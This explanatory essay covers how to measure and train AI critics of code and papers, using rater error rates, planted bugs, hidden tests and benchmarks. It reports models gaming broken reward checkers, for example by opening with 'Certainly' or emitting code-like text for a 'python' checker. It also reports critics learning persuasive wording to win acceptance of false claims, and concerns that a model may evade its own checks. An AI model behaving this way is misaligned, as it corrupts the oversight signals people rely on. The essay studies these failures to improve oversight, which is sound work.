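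The raters must also do better than chance. If they accept true and false claims equally often, sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only a little above 1, small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. In the example above, the formula divides by 0.45, so a one-point error in the apparent precision becomes an error of more than two points in the result.

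The hardest condition to meet is that raters' error rates be the same for every critic compared. Suppose the 70% critic learns to sound more expert, so that raters accept 80% of its false claims instead of 50%. Its apparent precision rises to 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 90.5%, although its claims are no more accurate. A developer who applies the old error rates will estimate this critic's true precision at 90% and prefer it to the critic that really achieves 80%.

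Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal with real data. AI judges graded two models' answers to biology exam questions and were much better at telling right from wrong answers for one model than for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was more accurate. Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each model before deciding whether they can share a correction, but this takes much of the labeling effort that sharing was supposed to save.

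The *Nature* study contains a similar warning about comparing critics. Kim and colleagues turned their rubric into an automatic benchmark, in which an AI judge decides which criticisms deserve full marks. The benchmark covers 78 of the same 82 papers:

| Reviewer | Full marks from experts | Full marks from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
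| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The order is the same, but the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro grows from 10 points to more than 35. If the experts were right, a judge with the same error rates for every model could only have narrowed the gap. Either the judge favored some models' criticisms over others', or the experts' errors hid much of the real difference. The models may also have written somewhat different reviews for the benchmark, since the researchers used a later version of the reviewing software.

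Finally, a developer needs enough false claims to measure specificity, but a good critic makes few. If 20 of a critic's 100 claims are false and raters accept 10 of the 20, the best estimate is that raters accept half of all false claims, but with so few examples the real rate could easily be from 30% to 70%. Across that range, an apparent precision of 86% corrects to between 86% and 64%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of specificity rested on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

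This also assumes that the developer knows which 20 claims are false. Asking more raters won't identify them if the raters share the same mistakes. The developer needs claims whose truth can be known without relying on anyone's verdict, such as claims about flaws that someone planted.

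## Testing raters and critics against flaws that are already known

If someone deliberately puts an error into an artifact and records what it is, a rater can check whether a critic's claim describes that error without having to determine whether the claim is true. Often this only requires comparing two short texts.

McAleese and colleagues illustrate this with a small function that should create a list of *n* separate empty lists. The altered version repeats a single empty list *n* times. The person who planted this bug wrote in a description that editing any element would change all the lists. One critique complains that the function's name is not very descriptive, and even a rater who has never programmed can see that this doesn't match the description. Without the description, a rater judging a critique that does report the bug would have to know how Python treats repeated lists, or run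 the code. With it, the rater relies on the person who planted the bug, who already knew what the function should do and how the change breaks it.

Deciding whether a critique matches the known flaw still takes some judgment. A critique might point to the right line of code but complain that it is slow, or mention the symptom without the cause. A match also establishes only that the critic reported this one flaw, and the rest of the critique may be false.

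### Planting bugs for CriticGPT

OpenAI relied heavily on planted bugs when it trained and tested CriticGPT in 2024. The contractors worked in four steps:

1. They took a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and edited the code to add a subtle bug.
2. They described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's code.
3. They checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, and made the bug trickier if it did not. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule.
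4. They compared four critiques of the altered code, three by AI models and one based on their own description. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it reported the planted bug, missed other severe problems, or contained nitpicks or invented problems. They also ranked the critiques by overall quality.

McAleese and colleagues chose this method partly because contractors may struggle to check obscure claims or to notice what a critique has missed. Many of ChatGPT's answers also contain no severe bug, so a critic learns little from critiquing them.

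Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique reported the bug planted in the code than about whether it was comprehensive, included nitpicks or invented a problem. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when they had a description of a planted bug. They often disagreed when they had no description and the code was ordinary ChatGPT output that had received low ratings. The description probably helped, but the planted bugs were also more severe than the ones people had caught in ChatGPT's own code, so it may have been easier to see which critique had missed something important.

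The researchers also trained some critics only on ratings of unaltered code. These critics did much worse at finding both planted bugs and bugs that people had caught earlier. GPT-4 scored the critics in this comparison, and the researchers did not follow up with human evaluations. They suspect that inconsistent ratings produced a poor reward model. The shortage of severe bugs in unaltered code could also explain the result, and the comparison can't separate the two causes.

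Even when contractors knew the bug, they typically rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally judged an AI critique more helpful or comprehensive than their own. Raters can use the description of the bug to check whether a critique mentions it, but their overall rankings can still be biased. For the final evaluation, the researchers made sure that nobody rated a critique they had written.

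In that evaluation, AI critics caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge (of particular Python libraries, for example), and finally to the difficulty of the bugs. The way the bugs were selected should have put the AI critics at a disadvantage, since contractors were supposed to keep only bugs that an AI critic had missed at least once.

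CriticGPT is now mostly of historical interest. It was a version of GPT-4 that read short pieces of code and could not look at other files. OpenAI's December 2025 reviewer could open a whole project and run it, and the November 2026 Claude reviewers could write and run their own tests. A critic that can run a program can show the rater what the program does, so the rater depends less on someone having planted the bug.

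### Nine errors in a medical paper

The BMJ, a British medical journal, had tested its human reviewers in a similar way years earlier. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial that randomly assigned 607 reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training. The researchers sent all of them the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors inserted. Between 418 and 522 of them assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

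Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. The averages for the other two papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomization, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper reported this error, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to expect reviewers to detect most major errors, particularly those concerning the study's context. This fits the difficulty raters have with context, since recognising such an error may take knowledge from outside the paper, whereas a faulty randomization procedure is described in it.

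Reviewers may have noticed more than they reported. In an earlier BMJ test with eight planted errors, none of the 300 reviewers reported more than five. One of them later wrote to Times Higher Education that the paper had seemed beyond saving, so the review listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list on request. But stopping early is unlikely to explain most of the missed errors in the larger trial, because reviewers who did not reject the papers found even fewer errors than those who did.

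Training helped a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to 2022, found one trial that measured error detection. Trained reviewers identified an average of 3.25 of nine errors, and untrained reviewers identified 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result. A summary of the BMJ trial on a website run by ASAPbio, a group working to reform scientific publishing, reports that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. All three papers contained serious errors, so we can't tell whether training would make reviewers harsher on a sound paper.

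The BMJ trial measured how well people find flaws but didn't test how well they confirm flaws that others have found. A reviewer who missed the biased randomization might have confirmed it immediately if a critic had pointed to the relevant sentence.

Another experiment did check people's judgments of critiques against known flaws. Callaham and colleagues, in a study in the medical journal JAMA, sent a fictitious manuscript to reviewers whose work editors had already been rating. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many of its flaws as poorly rated ones. Neither how often a reviewer recommended acceptance nor how often the journal's decision matched the recommendation was a good guide to how many flaws the reviewer would report.

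The editors' opinions gave some information about who finds flaws, which is encouraging for organisations that rely on ratings of whole reviews. But a count of flaws found leaves out false alarms, which also tend to increase with the number of claims. Editors may also have favoured long reviews, as the evaluators in the padding trial at NeurIPS did. And because the editors rated reviewers in general, we can't tell from this result whether they could recognise a particular false criticism.

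### Other ways of knowing the answer

Planting a flaw is only one way to get a reference against which to check a claim. Other references leave different questions open:

| Reference | What it settles | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| An error that an expert has marked | A qualified person considers this an error | Whether other experts would identify the same error |
| A hidden test that the work fails | The work does not behave as the test expects | Whether anyone asked for that behavior |
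| A correction published later | Those responsible accept that there was an error | How much it mattered, and what nobody has corrected yet |
| A failing test or working demonstration attached to the claim | The work does what the critic describes | Whether that is wrong, and whether it could do harm |
| A formal proof | Whether the work obeys an exact rule in every case the proof covers | Whether the rule expresses what people want |

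### Errors marked by experts

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long answers to difficult questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts had validated the answers as correct or marked what was wrong with them. The researchers tested whether AI models could tell flawed answers from correct ones and identify the same error as the expert. GPT-4o was about as good as several other models at recognising flawed answers to a set of science questions, but worse at explaining what was wrong with them. A developer who scored only the verdicts could therefore give credit to a critic that rejected a flawed answer for the wrong reason.

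The task in one of the programming datasets is close to the rater's job, because the work under review is an argument about whether a program is correct. When an argument was mistaken, a human expert's explanation of the mistake matched the reference explanation 60% of the time, compared with 77% for the best AI model.

The researchers then looked only at arguments that gave the right verdict on the program but misidentified its errors. The human experts matched the reference in 26% of these cases, and the best model did so in 40%. Recchia and colleagues found that both people and models often missed subtle errors in an argument whose conclusion was right. A rater who knows that a program is broken may likewise accept a critique with the right verdict without noticing that it identifies the wrong line as the cause.

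But the 26% also reflects how often two experts describe the same error, and the researchers think some errors may have no single right description. To see how ambiguous an error's location can be, they gave OpenAI's o3 both the correct and the flawed versions of some answers and asked it to find the first error. It agreed with the people who had written the answers 79% of the time in science and 91% in mathematics. People can reasonably disagree about which line is wrong when an early slip becomes harmful only three lines later. Developers who use marked errors as a reference should therefore expect even a perfect critic to fail to match some of them. An AI model also judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and it may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

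### Patches that fail hidden tests

In software, a developer can keep some tests secret and see whether a reviewer rejects code that fails them. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) this way in November for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Two of the researchers work at Trust My Bot, which makes software that uses such AI reviewers.

The models reviewed 90 patches (proposed code changes) that AI agents had written to fix reported issues in Django, a web framework. Every patch had passed the standard tests, but 60 failed a stricter set. Each model reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, for 810 reviews in total. The models could read the project and run code, but had no access to the stricter tests or the official solutions.

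The hidden tests mislabeled some patches. When the researchers later rechecked all 90 labels against written rules, they changed 11. Seven "wrong" patches had failed only because a test required a detail the issue never specified, such as the wording of a message, and another had failed only because the test was broken. Three "correct" patches failed on inputs that the tests had not covered. This left 55 wrong patches and 35 correct ones.

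Depending on the model and effort, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. Opus at high effort did best overall, but still accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches. Its recall may be better than this suggests, because another AI model judged that for 32 of the 55, the issue did not require the behavior that the failing test checked. Opus had accepted 17 of those 32, and it accepted 8 of the other 23, or 35%. These judgments are uncertain because one model made them after the results were in, but a human rater using the hidden tests as a reference would also have to decide what the issue required.

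The result also depends on whether a reviewer has to reject the patch or only mention the defect. Across all settings, the models rejected a wrong patch in 205 of 495 reviews (41%), and in 146 of these (29% of the total) they clearly named the defect that made the patch wrong. In another 111 reviews, they clearly named the defect but accepted the patch anyway. Counting every clear mention, whatever the verdict, gives a recall of 257 out of 495 (52%). AI models sorted these reviews too, and nobody checked the sorting by hand.

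Hidden tests also lose value if the reviewer already knows the official solution. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that did not appear in that text, so it had probably seen many of the fixes in training. It accepted wrong patches more often when it could recall the whole fix. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have accepted patches because they resembled the fix it remembered, although issues with well-known fixes may be harder to review.

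### Later corrections

Published corrections are a source of errors that nobody planted. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 medical articles included in systematic reviews. Of these, 24 had at least one correction, and the corrections listed 38 errors. Six errors were major enough to affect a study's conclusions, 20 were minor and 12 were trivial. To test a critic, a developer could give it the original article and see whether it reports the error that the journal later corrected. Six major errors would make a small test, though, and the corrections may be in the model's training data.

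The absence of a correction is much weaker evidence about whether a work has flaws. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 trial reports that journals had retracted with 50 they had not. Researchers who did not know which were which found 348 discrepancies in the retracted reports and 131 in the others. Half of the unretracted reports had none, but some had many. If a critic reports an error in an article that has never been corrected, the error may well be real. The same is true of an error reported in a program whose author never changed the code in response.

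### Demonstrations and proofs

A critic can often give evidence for its claim. Of the 232 reviews in which the Claude models rejected a patch, 216 included a specific input and its output, or a command the model had run and its result. A rater can repeat such a demonstration in minutes, without a planted bug or an expert's annotations. Getting the same result on the actual work confirms what the critic observed.

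A critic's test can still contain the critic's own misunderstanding. In the "/safedir" example, a critic could write a test that tries to save a file through the function. The test would fail every time because the function opens files only for reading, but the rater still wouldn't know whether the function should save files. A test that requests "/safedir_evil/passwords.txt" is much better evidence of a flaw, because the task prohibits access to files outside the directory.

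A failed demonstration does not refute a claim that code is flawed, because another example might work. A formal proof can refute such a claim. Someone writes a rule, such as "for every path, the function returns a file inside the directory or raises an error", in a precise mathematical language, and a program checks each step of a proof that the code obeys it. If the proof passes, any claim that some path breaks the rule is false.

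The rater must still check that the rule matches what people want. Suppose the rule defines "inside the directory" as "the path starts with the characters /safedir". The faulty function obeys this rule, and a proof that it does would seem to refute the valid criticism about "/safedir_evil". The proof also depends on assumptions about the operating system, for example that nobody replaces the file after the check and before the program opens it. For most essays and research plans, no rule is exact enough to allow a proof.

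### Planted flaws and natural ones

A critic that is good at finding planted flaws may do worse on naturally occurring ones. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but only 63% of the time on code with bugs that people had caught in ChatGPT's work. McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT, without its search method, had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, which a developer who tested it only on planted bugs would not have noticed.

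Natural bugs from old labels have a different bias, because somebody had already found them. They were less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to catch. Neither set represents the natural bugs that everyone missed, which are the ones overseers most need a critic to find. Recchia and colleagues also caution that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of an AI model that is trying to deceive its judges.

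Planting a bug can also leave traces. If the altered line looks different from the code around it, a critic could learn to spot the editing without understanding the bug. To check for this, the OpenAI researchers trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so there was no obvious sign of editing. Larger models did better, but they may have been recognising the bugs rather than the editing.

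### Real flaws that are not on the list

A reference list contains only known flaws. Suppose a critic makes ten claims about a program with one planted bug. One claim describes the planted bug, six describe other real problems, and three are false. The critic's precision is 70%, but a developer who counted every claim that didn't match the planted bug as a false alarm would report 10%.

The Claude experiment shows how large this effect can be. The reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and each rejection counted as a false alarm. AI models then examined the main claim in each rejection. They judged that 24 claims described real defects, of which 18 were also in the official solution, five were outside the scope of the issue, and one was within it. They judged that one claim described a nonexistent defect, and they could not settle the other two. The rejections may still have been wrong,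 because a patch doesn't have to repair everything around it. But a developer who took all 27 as evidence that the critic reports nonexistent bugs would train it not to report real ones.

Recall measured against known flaws applies only to similar flaws. Someone still has to judge the critic's claims that match none of the known flaws, as CriticGPT's contractors did when they looked for invented problems.

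### Work without the flaw

If every artifact in a test has a flaw, a critic that calls everything flawed gets a perfect score. The test also needs control artifacts without the flaw, because AI models that are asked to criticise something nearly always do.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six AI models short claims backed by statistics and asked for a statistical review. Some of the statistics were impossible. One claim about customer retention, based on a sample of 2,400, gave a range of uncertainty only 0.06 percentage points wide. Claude Opus 4.5 estimated that this range was 50 to 60 times too narrow. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones.

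The researchers therefore counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. By this measure, the models found the impossible range 95% to 100% of the time. They identified the impossibly small *p*-value in a marketing claim in at most 23% of reviews, and two models never did. If the test had included no valid claims and had not required reviews to name the flaw, all six models would have seemed perfect at both tasks.

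Pradhan and Goley also had the models weigh several conflicting sources, and gave them a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for. Some models then relied less on the source with impossible statistics, but all of these models also relied less on the same source when its statistics were valid. A developer who tested the checklist only on faulty sources would have wrongly concluded that it improved the models' judgment, when it had made them more suspicious of the source whether or not its statistics were valid.

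How much a critic objects also depends on its instructions. The Claude reviewers had to pass or fail each patch, and could fail it only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Opus rejected two of the 35 correct patches at each level of effort. Including correct work as a control lets a developer measure how much of a critic's apparent skill comes from a prompt that invites complaints.

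Flawless controls are hard to find, since even published papers and official software fixes contain errors. It is easier to use two versions of the same artifact, one with the planted flaw and one without, even though the unaltered version may have other flaws. If a critic makes the same complaint about both versions, it has not detected the planted flaw.

Pairs like this can also measure the raters' error rates, which a developer needs to correct a critic's apparent precision. Some raters could see the critique that editing one list changes them all alongside the altered function, which repeats a single list and so makes the critique true. Others could see the same critique alongside the original function, which creates a separate list each time and so makes it false. The share of the first group who accept the critique gives the raters' sensitivity, and the share of the second group who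 reject it gives their specificity.

These false claims may be easier to reject than a critic's real mistakes, which often depend on a fact in another file. A developer can make the test more realistic by collecting a critic's actual false alarms, each refuted by a proof or by someone who knows the whole program. Raters should not know which claims are part of the test, or they may check those more carefully than the rest.

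## Training and grading an AI critic on human verdicts

A developer who knows how often raters accept false claims can correct a critic's score for those errors. Training a critic on those raters' verdicts is riskier, because the critic changes in response to their mistakes.

Take the critic whose claims are true 80% of the time but which appears to have a precision of 86%, because raters accept 95% of its true claims and half of its false ones. Call it critic A. Critic B's claims are true only 70% of the time, but it writes so convincingly that raters accept 70% of its false ones. If they also accept 95% of its true ones, its apparent precision is

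0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70 = 87.5%

A developer who chooses by this score will pick the worse critic. B scores higher than A whenever raters accept more than 65% of B's false claims. A and B could also be the same critic before and after training. If training rewards accepted claims, it pushes A towards B, even though the raters are no more careless than before.

### Errors that slow training and errors that a critic learns

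When a rater accidentally clicks the wrong button, the mistake doesn't depend on how the critique is written, so a critic can't learn to cause it. With enough labels, such mistakes largely cancel out. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on partly random labels. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the model scored 80% with 25% random labels, close to its score with clean labels. It scored 76% with 50% random labels and 53% with entirely random labels, where guessing gives 50%.

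*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how much random error training can tolerate when a checker decides which outputs to reward. The answer depends on

J = share of correct outputs accepted − share of incorrect outputs accepted

J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the correction for rater error divides by it. It is 0.95 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.45 for critic A and 0.25 for critic B. As long as J is positive, rater errors mainly slow learning. If J is zero, true and false claims earn the same reward on average, so the critic has no incentive to tell the truth.

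That analysis assumes the error rates stay fixed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that a model can learn to trigger or avoid. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimals, with an automatic checker they had deliberately broken in various ways. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a sound checker.

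Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. One checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with that word and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but they stopped improving too early. Another checker accepted any answer containing "python", and the models began writing text that looked like code and then giving an arbitrary number as the answer. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), reports accuracy of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" checker and 0.6% with the "python" checker.

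The error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the outcome. A checker that accepts every answer containing a rare word makes few mistakes until the model learns to use that word. Raters might similarly tend to accept certain kinds of claims from a critic without checking them, such as warnings about faults that occur only under unusual timing. If the critic rarely makes such claims at first, a test of the raters before training will show little sign of the problem.

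Egashira and colleagues also tried a checker that accepted answers close to the right number. After about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly everything, so the models had little left to learn from. Labels on critiques can also be too lenient. A developer who counts the "poor reasoning" flags in the Counsel dataset as correct rewards the critic for finding the right place but not for improving its explanation.

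Random errors can also be harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. One model improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors, but another collapsed with only 30% reversed. A checker's errors can also change during training. One AI checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

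These experiments used automatic checkers, so they are indirect evidence about human raters. The best-known experiment with people, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, had faults in its training code. But people accept some kinds of false claim more readily than others, and training a critic on their verdicts can reinforce those kinds.

Raters are also more reliable on some items than others. In an example from *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), nearly all raters will mark down an assistant that moves a meeting to 2 PM when it was asked for 10 AM, but they will disagree about whether a person in distress needs practical help or sympathy. A reward model trained in the usual way can memorise the mistaken labels on the items where raters err most. Pan and colleagues therefore use a few carefully checked labels to estimate how likely each item's ordinary label is to be wrong, and adjust the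 training accordingly. They prove that this gives the same result on average as training on clean labels, if the estimates are right.

Someone still has to decide what the clean labels are. In the second example, Pan and colleagues assume that the practical reply is better and that raters who prefer sympathy are mistaken. Likewise, whoever checks the label on the read-only comment has to decide what the "/safedir" function is for.

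### Rewarding better revisions

A developer can rely less on raters by testing whether a critique helps someone improve the work. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with MultiCritique, a system described in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*. Four AI models criticised the same answer, and GPT-4 sorted each claimed flaw into one of seven quality categories. The researchers used these categories to pair better critiques with worse ones. Because GPT-4 makes mistakes, they also had four small models each revise the answer eight times in response to each critique. They kept a pair only if the critique GPT-4 had rated higher led to better revisions on average. They trained a reward model on the remaining pairs, then used it to train the critic.

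GPT-4 scored the critic's critiques at 5.71 out of 10 before this stage and 6.07 after it. When the researchers skipped the revision test and trained the critic on the unfiltered pairs, it got worse, scoring 4.84.

People had already defined the seven categories and scored how serious each one is, although Lan and colleagues write that this stage requires no human annotation. A reward model judged most of the revisions, and developers usually train such models on human ratings. A revision can also be better for reasons unrelated to whether the critique is true. If a false critique leads the author to rewrite a function, the new version may happen to fix a different bug.

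*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reward model with an answer key. One model solves a mathematics problem, the critic comments, and the first model tries again. The simplest approach is to reward the critic according to whether the second answer is correct, but this produced critics that were either too timid or too aggressive. One version gave the critic 1 point if a wrong answer became right and 0.2 if a right answer stayed right. That critic could lose only 0.2 by attacking a correct answer, and its advice too often turned right answers into wrong ones. Two other versions rewarded a correct second answer or an improvement on the first, and their critics too often encouraged the first model to leave a wrong answer unchanged.

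Xi and colleagues fixed this by training in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward when the revised answer is right, plus a smaller one for still judging the original correctly. On competition problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B got 45.7% right on its own and 58.4% after revising its answers with the critic's help. The critic judged 85% of the original answers correctly, compared with 71% for the best competing critic trained only on the results of revisions.

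Here the answer key supplies the human judgment. The method works for problems with known answers, and hidden tests could serve as the key for some code. But there is no answer key for whether a function should write to files. Neither reward measures whether the critic's explanation is correct, so a critic can earn the full reward by calling a wrong answer wrong for a bad reason, as long as the solver then finds the right answer.

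### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

When a model only has to say which of two answers is better, it can guess, so its reasons are often bad. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the better answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure was 34%.

Wang and colleagues therefore give a model extra reward if it picks the right answer and its main criticisms match those a person wrote. To test the idea, they labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% of them correctly when it judged them directly, and 92% when it compared their main points with those of the human critiques. Two models trained with the extra reward did better than the same models trained only to pick the right answer.

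Human critiques are expensive, so Wang and colleagues train another model to predict how well a critique would match a human one. They keep updating this model as the critic learns because its predictions would otherwise become less accurate.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* uses a stricter reward, which multiplies a score for matching the human reasons by a score for the right verdict. A right verdict with none of the human reasons therefore earns nothing. Models trained this way scored 87.1% and 82.0% on two tests of judging answers, 3 and 7 percentage points above models trained on verdicts alone. With this reward, a model gave 37% of the human reasons, compared with 25% under verdict-only training. The best existing models gave only about 40%, and according to the paper, human annotation will probably remain necessary for the foreseeable future.

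Both methods make it harder to earn a reward by guessing. But a critic gets no credit for reporting a real flaw that no person mentioned, which is a serious drawback if the critic's job is to find what people miss.

### Separating the training checker from the reviewer

An AI critic can also score the code another model writes during training. OpenAI designs this critic separately from the one that comments on programmers' work, and Trębacz and colleagues give several reasons for doing so.

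The reviewer's false alarms take up people's time, but nobody has to read the training checker's, so the checker can be over-sensitive and catch as many errors as possible. During training, the checker can also use extra details about the task that make the code's purpose clear, while the reviewer has to comment on real projects with incomplete instructions and changing conventions.

A model that learns to satisfy a checker may write overcautious or stylised code. If the same checker also reviewed finished work, it might approve the code it had encouraged, even if people found that code frustrating to use.

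The arithmetic experiments partly support this division. A checker that rejected good answers mostly delayed training, while one that accepted bad answers could ruin it. An over-sensitive code checker makes the first, less harmful kind of mistake. But the models in those experiments recovered by avoiding whatever the checker rejected, which is also how a model would learn to write overcautious code.

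At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes and reviews code, so the two systems aren't independent even though they are designed separately. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks, but acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure this.

They also acknowledge that their test of the reviewer at different computing budgets can't score new findings, because it counts only issues that an earlier version of the reviewer had reported and people had confirmed.

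Suppose there are 100 confirmed issues. One reviewer reports 80 of them and nothing else. Another reports 70, plus 40 real bugs that nobody had noticed. The test scores the first reviewer higher, 80% to 70%, although the second found 110 real bugs. The second reviewer's score would be the same if all 40 new reports were false alarms. Because the issues came from an earlier AI reviewer, the test is also biased towards the kinds of bugs such reviewers already find.

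People can fill the gap only by judging the new findings. More than 80% of the reactions OpenAI gets from programmers who use the reviewer are positive, but a false claim can also get a positive reaction if it is convincing.

### PeerReview Bench

The automatic benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from their *Nature* study is called PeerReview Bench. It lets developers grade new AI reviewers without paying scientists each time. Precision is the share of a reviewer's criticisms to which the AI judge gives full marks. Recall is the share of the best human criticisms, those the experts had given full marks, that the AI reviewer also makes. The final score, F1, combines the two:

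F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either number is low. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of only 26.6%, which gives 41.4%.

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues reported 41.4% for GPT-5.4, 48.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 50.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Results for all twelve models ranged from 22.6% to 50.9%, and the highest was for the older Claude Opus 4.5. The project's website, CMU Paper Reviewer's *Expert Annotation Study*, adds no results for newer models.

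Part of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from a limit of five criticisms per paper, so a score of 50% does not mean a critic achieved half of what a good reviewer would. When Kim and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 up to 15, its F1 rose from 41.4% to 58.6%. Its precision barely changed, so it evidently had more good criticisms to make.

Kim and colleagues describe a substantial gap between the models and the human ceiling, but their table of scores doesn't include a human reviewer. In their other results, experts gave full marks to 48.2% of the criticisms by each paper's best human reviewer, and a typical human reviewer made 25.8% of the points in another's review. Treating these as precision and recall gives a rough human F1 of about 34%. The comparison with the models is loose, because the recall figure counts minor points as well as the best ones and experts did the judging instead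 of an AI. Still, it suggests that most of the models already score higher than a good human reviewer would.

Expert disagreement also limits the precision a critic could reach if experts judged it. Both experts gave full marks to 277 of the 908 criticisms they both rated. They disagreed about another 447, and one of them might have given full marks to each of these. Even if one did so every time, a criticism with full marks from one expert would have a 55% chance of getting them from the other (2 × 277 ÷ 1,001). Judging by how often experts gave full marks in the whole study, the real figure is probably around two-thirds. That would also be the precision, according to a second expert, of a critic that perfectly satisfied the first.

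GPT-5.4's 93.8% is far above that, probably because the AI judge accepts this kind of criticism more readily than the experts do. When Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 as a judge, it accepted 10 of the 25 AI-written criticisms that both experts had rejected, but only 3 of the 11 human-written ones. It also wrongly rejected 29 human criticisms and only 12 AI ones. These numbers are small, but they fit the judge's known bias towards precise technical language.

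This makes PeerReview Bench better suited to rough comparisons than to training. A critic trained on it could raise its score by making its false claims sound more technical, as critic B did. Measuring recall wouldn't reveal this, because recall depends only on whether the critic makes the same points as the human reviewers.

### A labelling plan for 1,000 comments

Suppose a developer can afford to label 1,000 of an AI critic's comments on code, and wants to use the labels both to grade the critic and to train it. The numbers and thresholds in this plan are judgment calls based on the evidence on raters, and nobody has tested the plan as a whole.

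The developer first splits the comments so that each makes one claim, then sorts them, setting aside those that are tests with known answers, by what someone would need to know to judge the claim. In this example, 300 comments require knowing what the code is for, 500 require knowing what it does, and the other 200 are tests.

| Comments | Number | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depend on what the code is for | 300 | The author | For 100 chosen at random, someone from another team who has reviewed the file |
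| Depend on what the code does | 500 | An outside rater | For 200 chosen at random and every other rejected comment, another outside rater |
| Correctly report a planted bug | 100 | An outside rater | None |
| Clean controls: claim a flaw that does not exist | 100 | An outside rater | None |

Before authors see a comment, someone asks them the question that the comment depends on, such as whether users need to edit the files. Authors who reject a comment must give a reason that another person can check. If an AI agent wrote the code, the comment goes to whoever requested the work.

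Outside raters can open the whole project and run the code. They name the line or test they based each verdict on. A second rater reviews every rejection because rejections were the less reliable verdict in the *Nature* study. If the two raters disagree, a third decides, and the developer keeps all three verdicts.

Of the 100 clean controls, 50 pair a comment about a planted bug with the original code, which doesn't contain the bug. The other 50 are the critic's past false alarms, which a test or someone who knows the program has refuted. With 100 false claims, an observed acceptance rate of 50% means the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

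The clean controls can also show whether raters respond to style. A random half keep the critic's wording, and in the other half the critic's claim is restated in one plain sentence.

Each rater judges about ten comments on the same program. If it takes 40 minutes to learn a program and 10 to check a claim, as estimated earlier, this averages 14 minutes per verdict. With second opinions, the outside raters and reviewers would need roughly 245 hours, and the authors another 50.

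Raters should answer "cannot tell" if they run out of time to finish the check that would settle the claim, if they can't open or run something they need, or if nobody with the authority to decide what the code should do has done so. They record which of these reasons applies and lose no pay. The developer leaves these comments out of training but includes them when reporting precision. If raters accept 350 of the 500 comments about what the code does, reject 75 and can't judge 75, the share they would accept if they could judge them all is between 70% and 85%. Leaving out the undecided comments would give 82% and hide that uncertainty.

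Some results should stop the developer from using the labels:

- **Raters can't tell true from false well enough.** The developer subtracts the share of false test comments that raters accept from the share of true ones. If the result is below 50 points, a real 10-point difference in precision between two critics would look like less than 5, even if raters made the same errors with both.
- **Style changes the verdict.** If raters accept false claims in the critic's own wording at least 20 points more often than the plain versions, training would reward the wording. With 50 comments in each group, the test can't reliably detect a much smaller difference.
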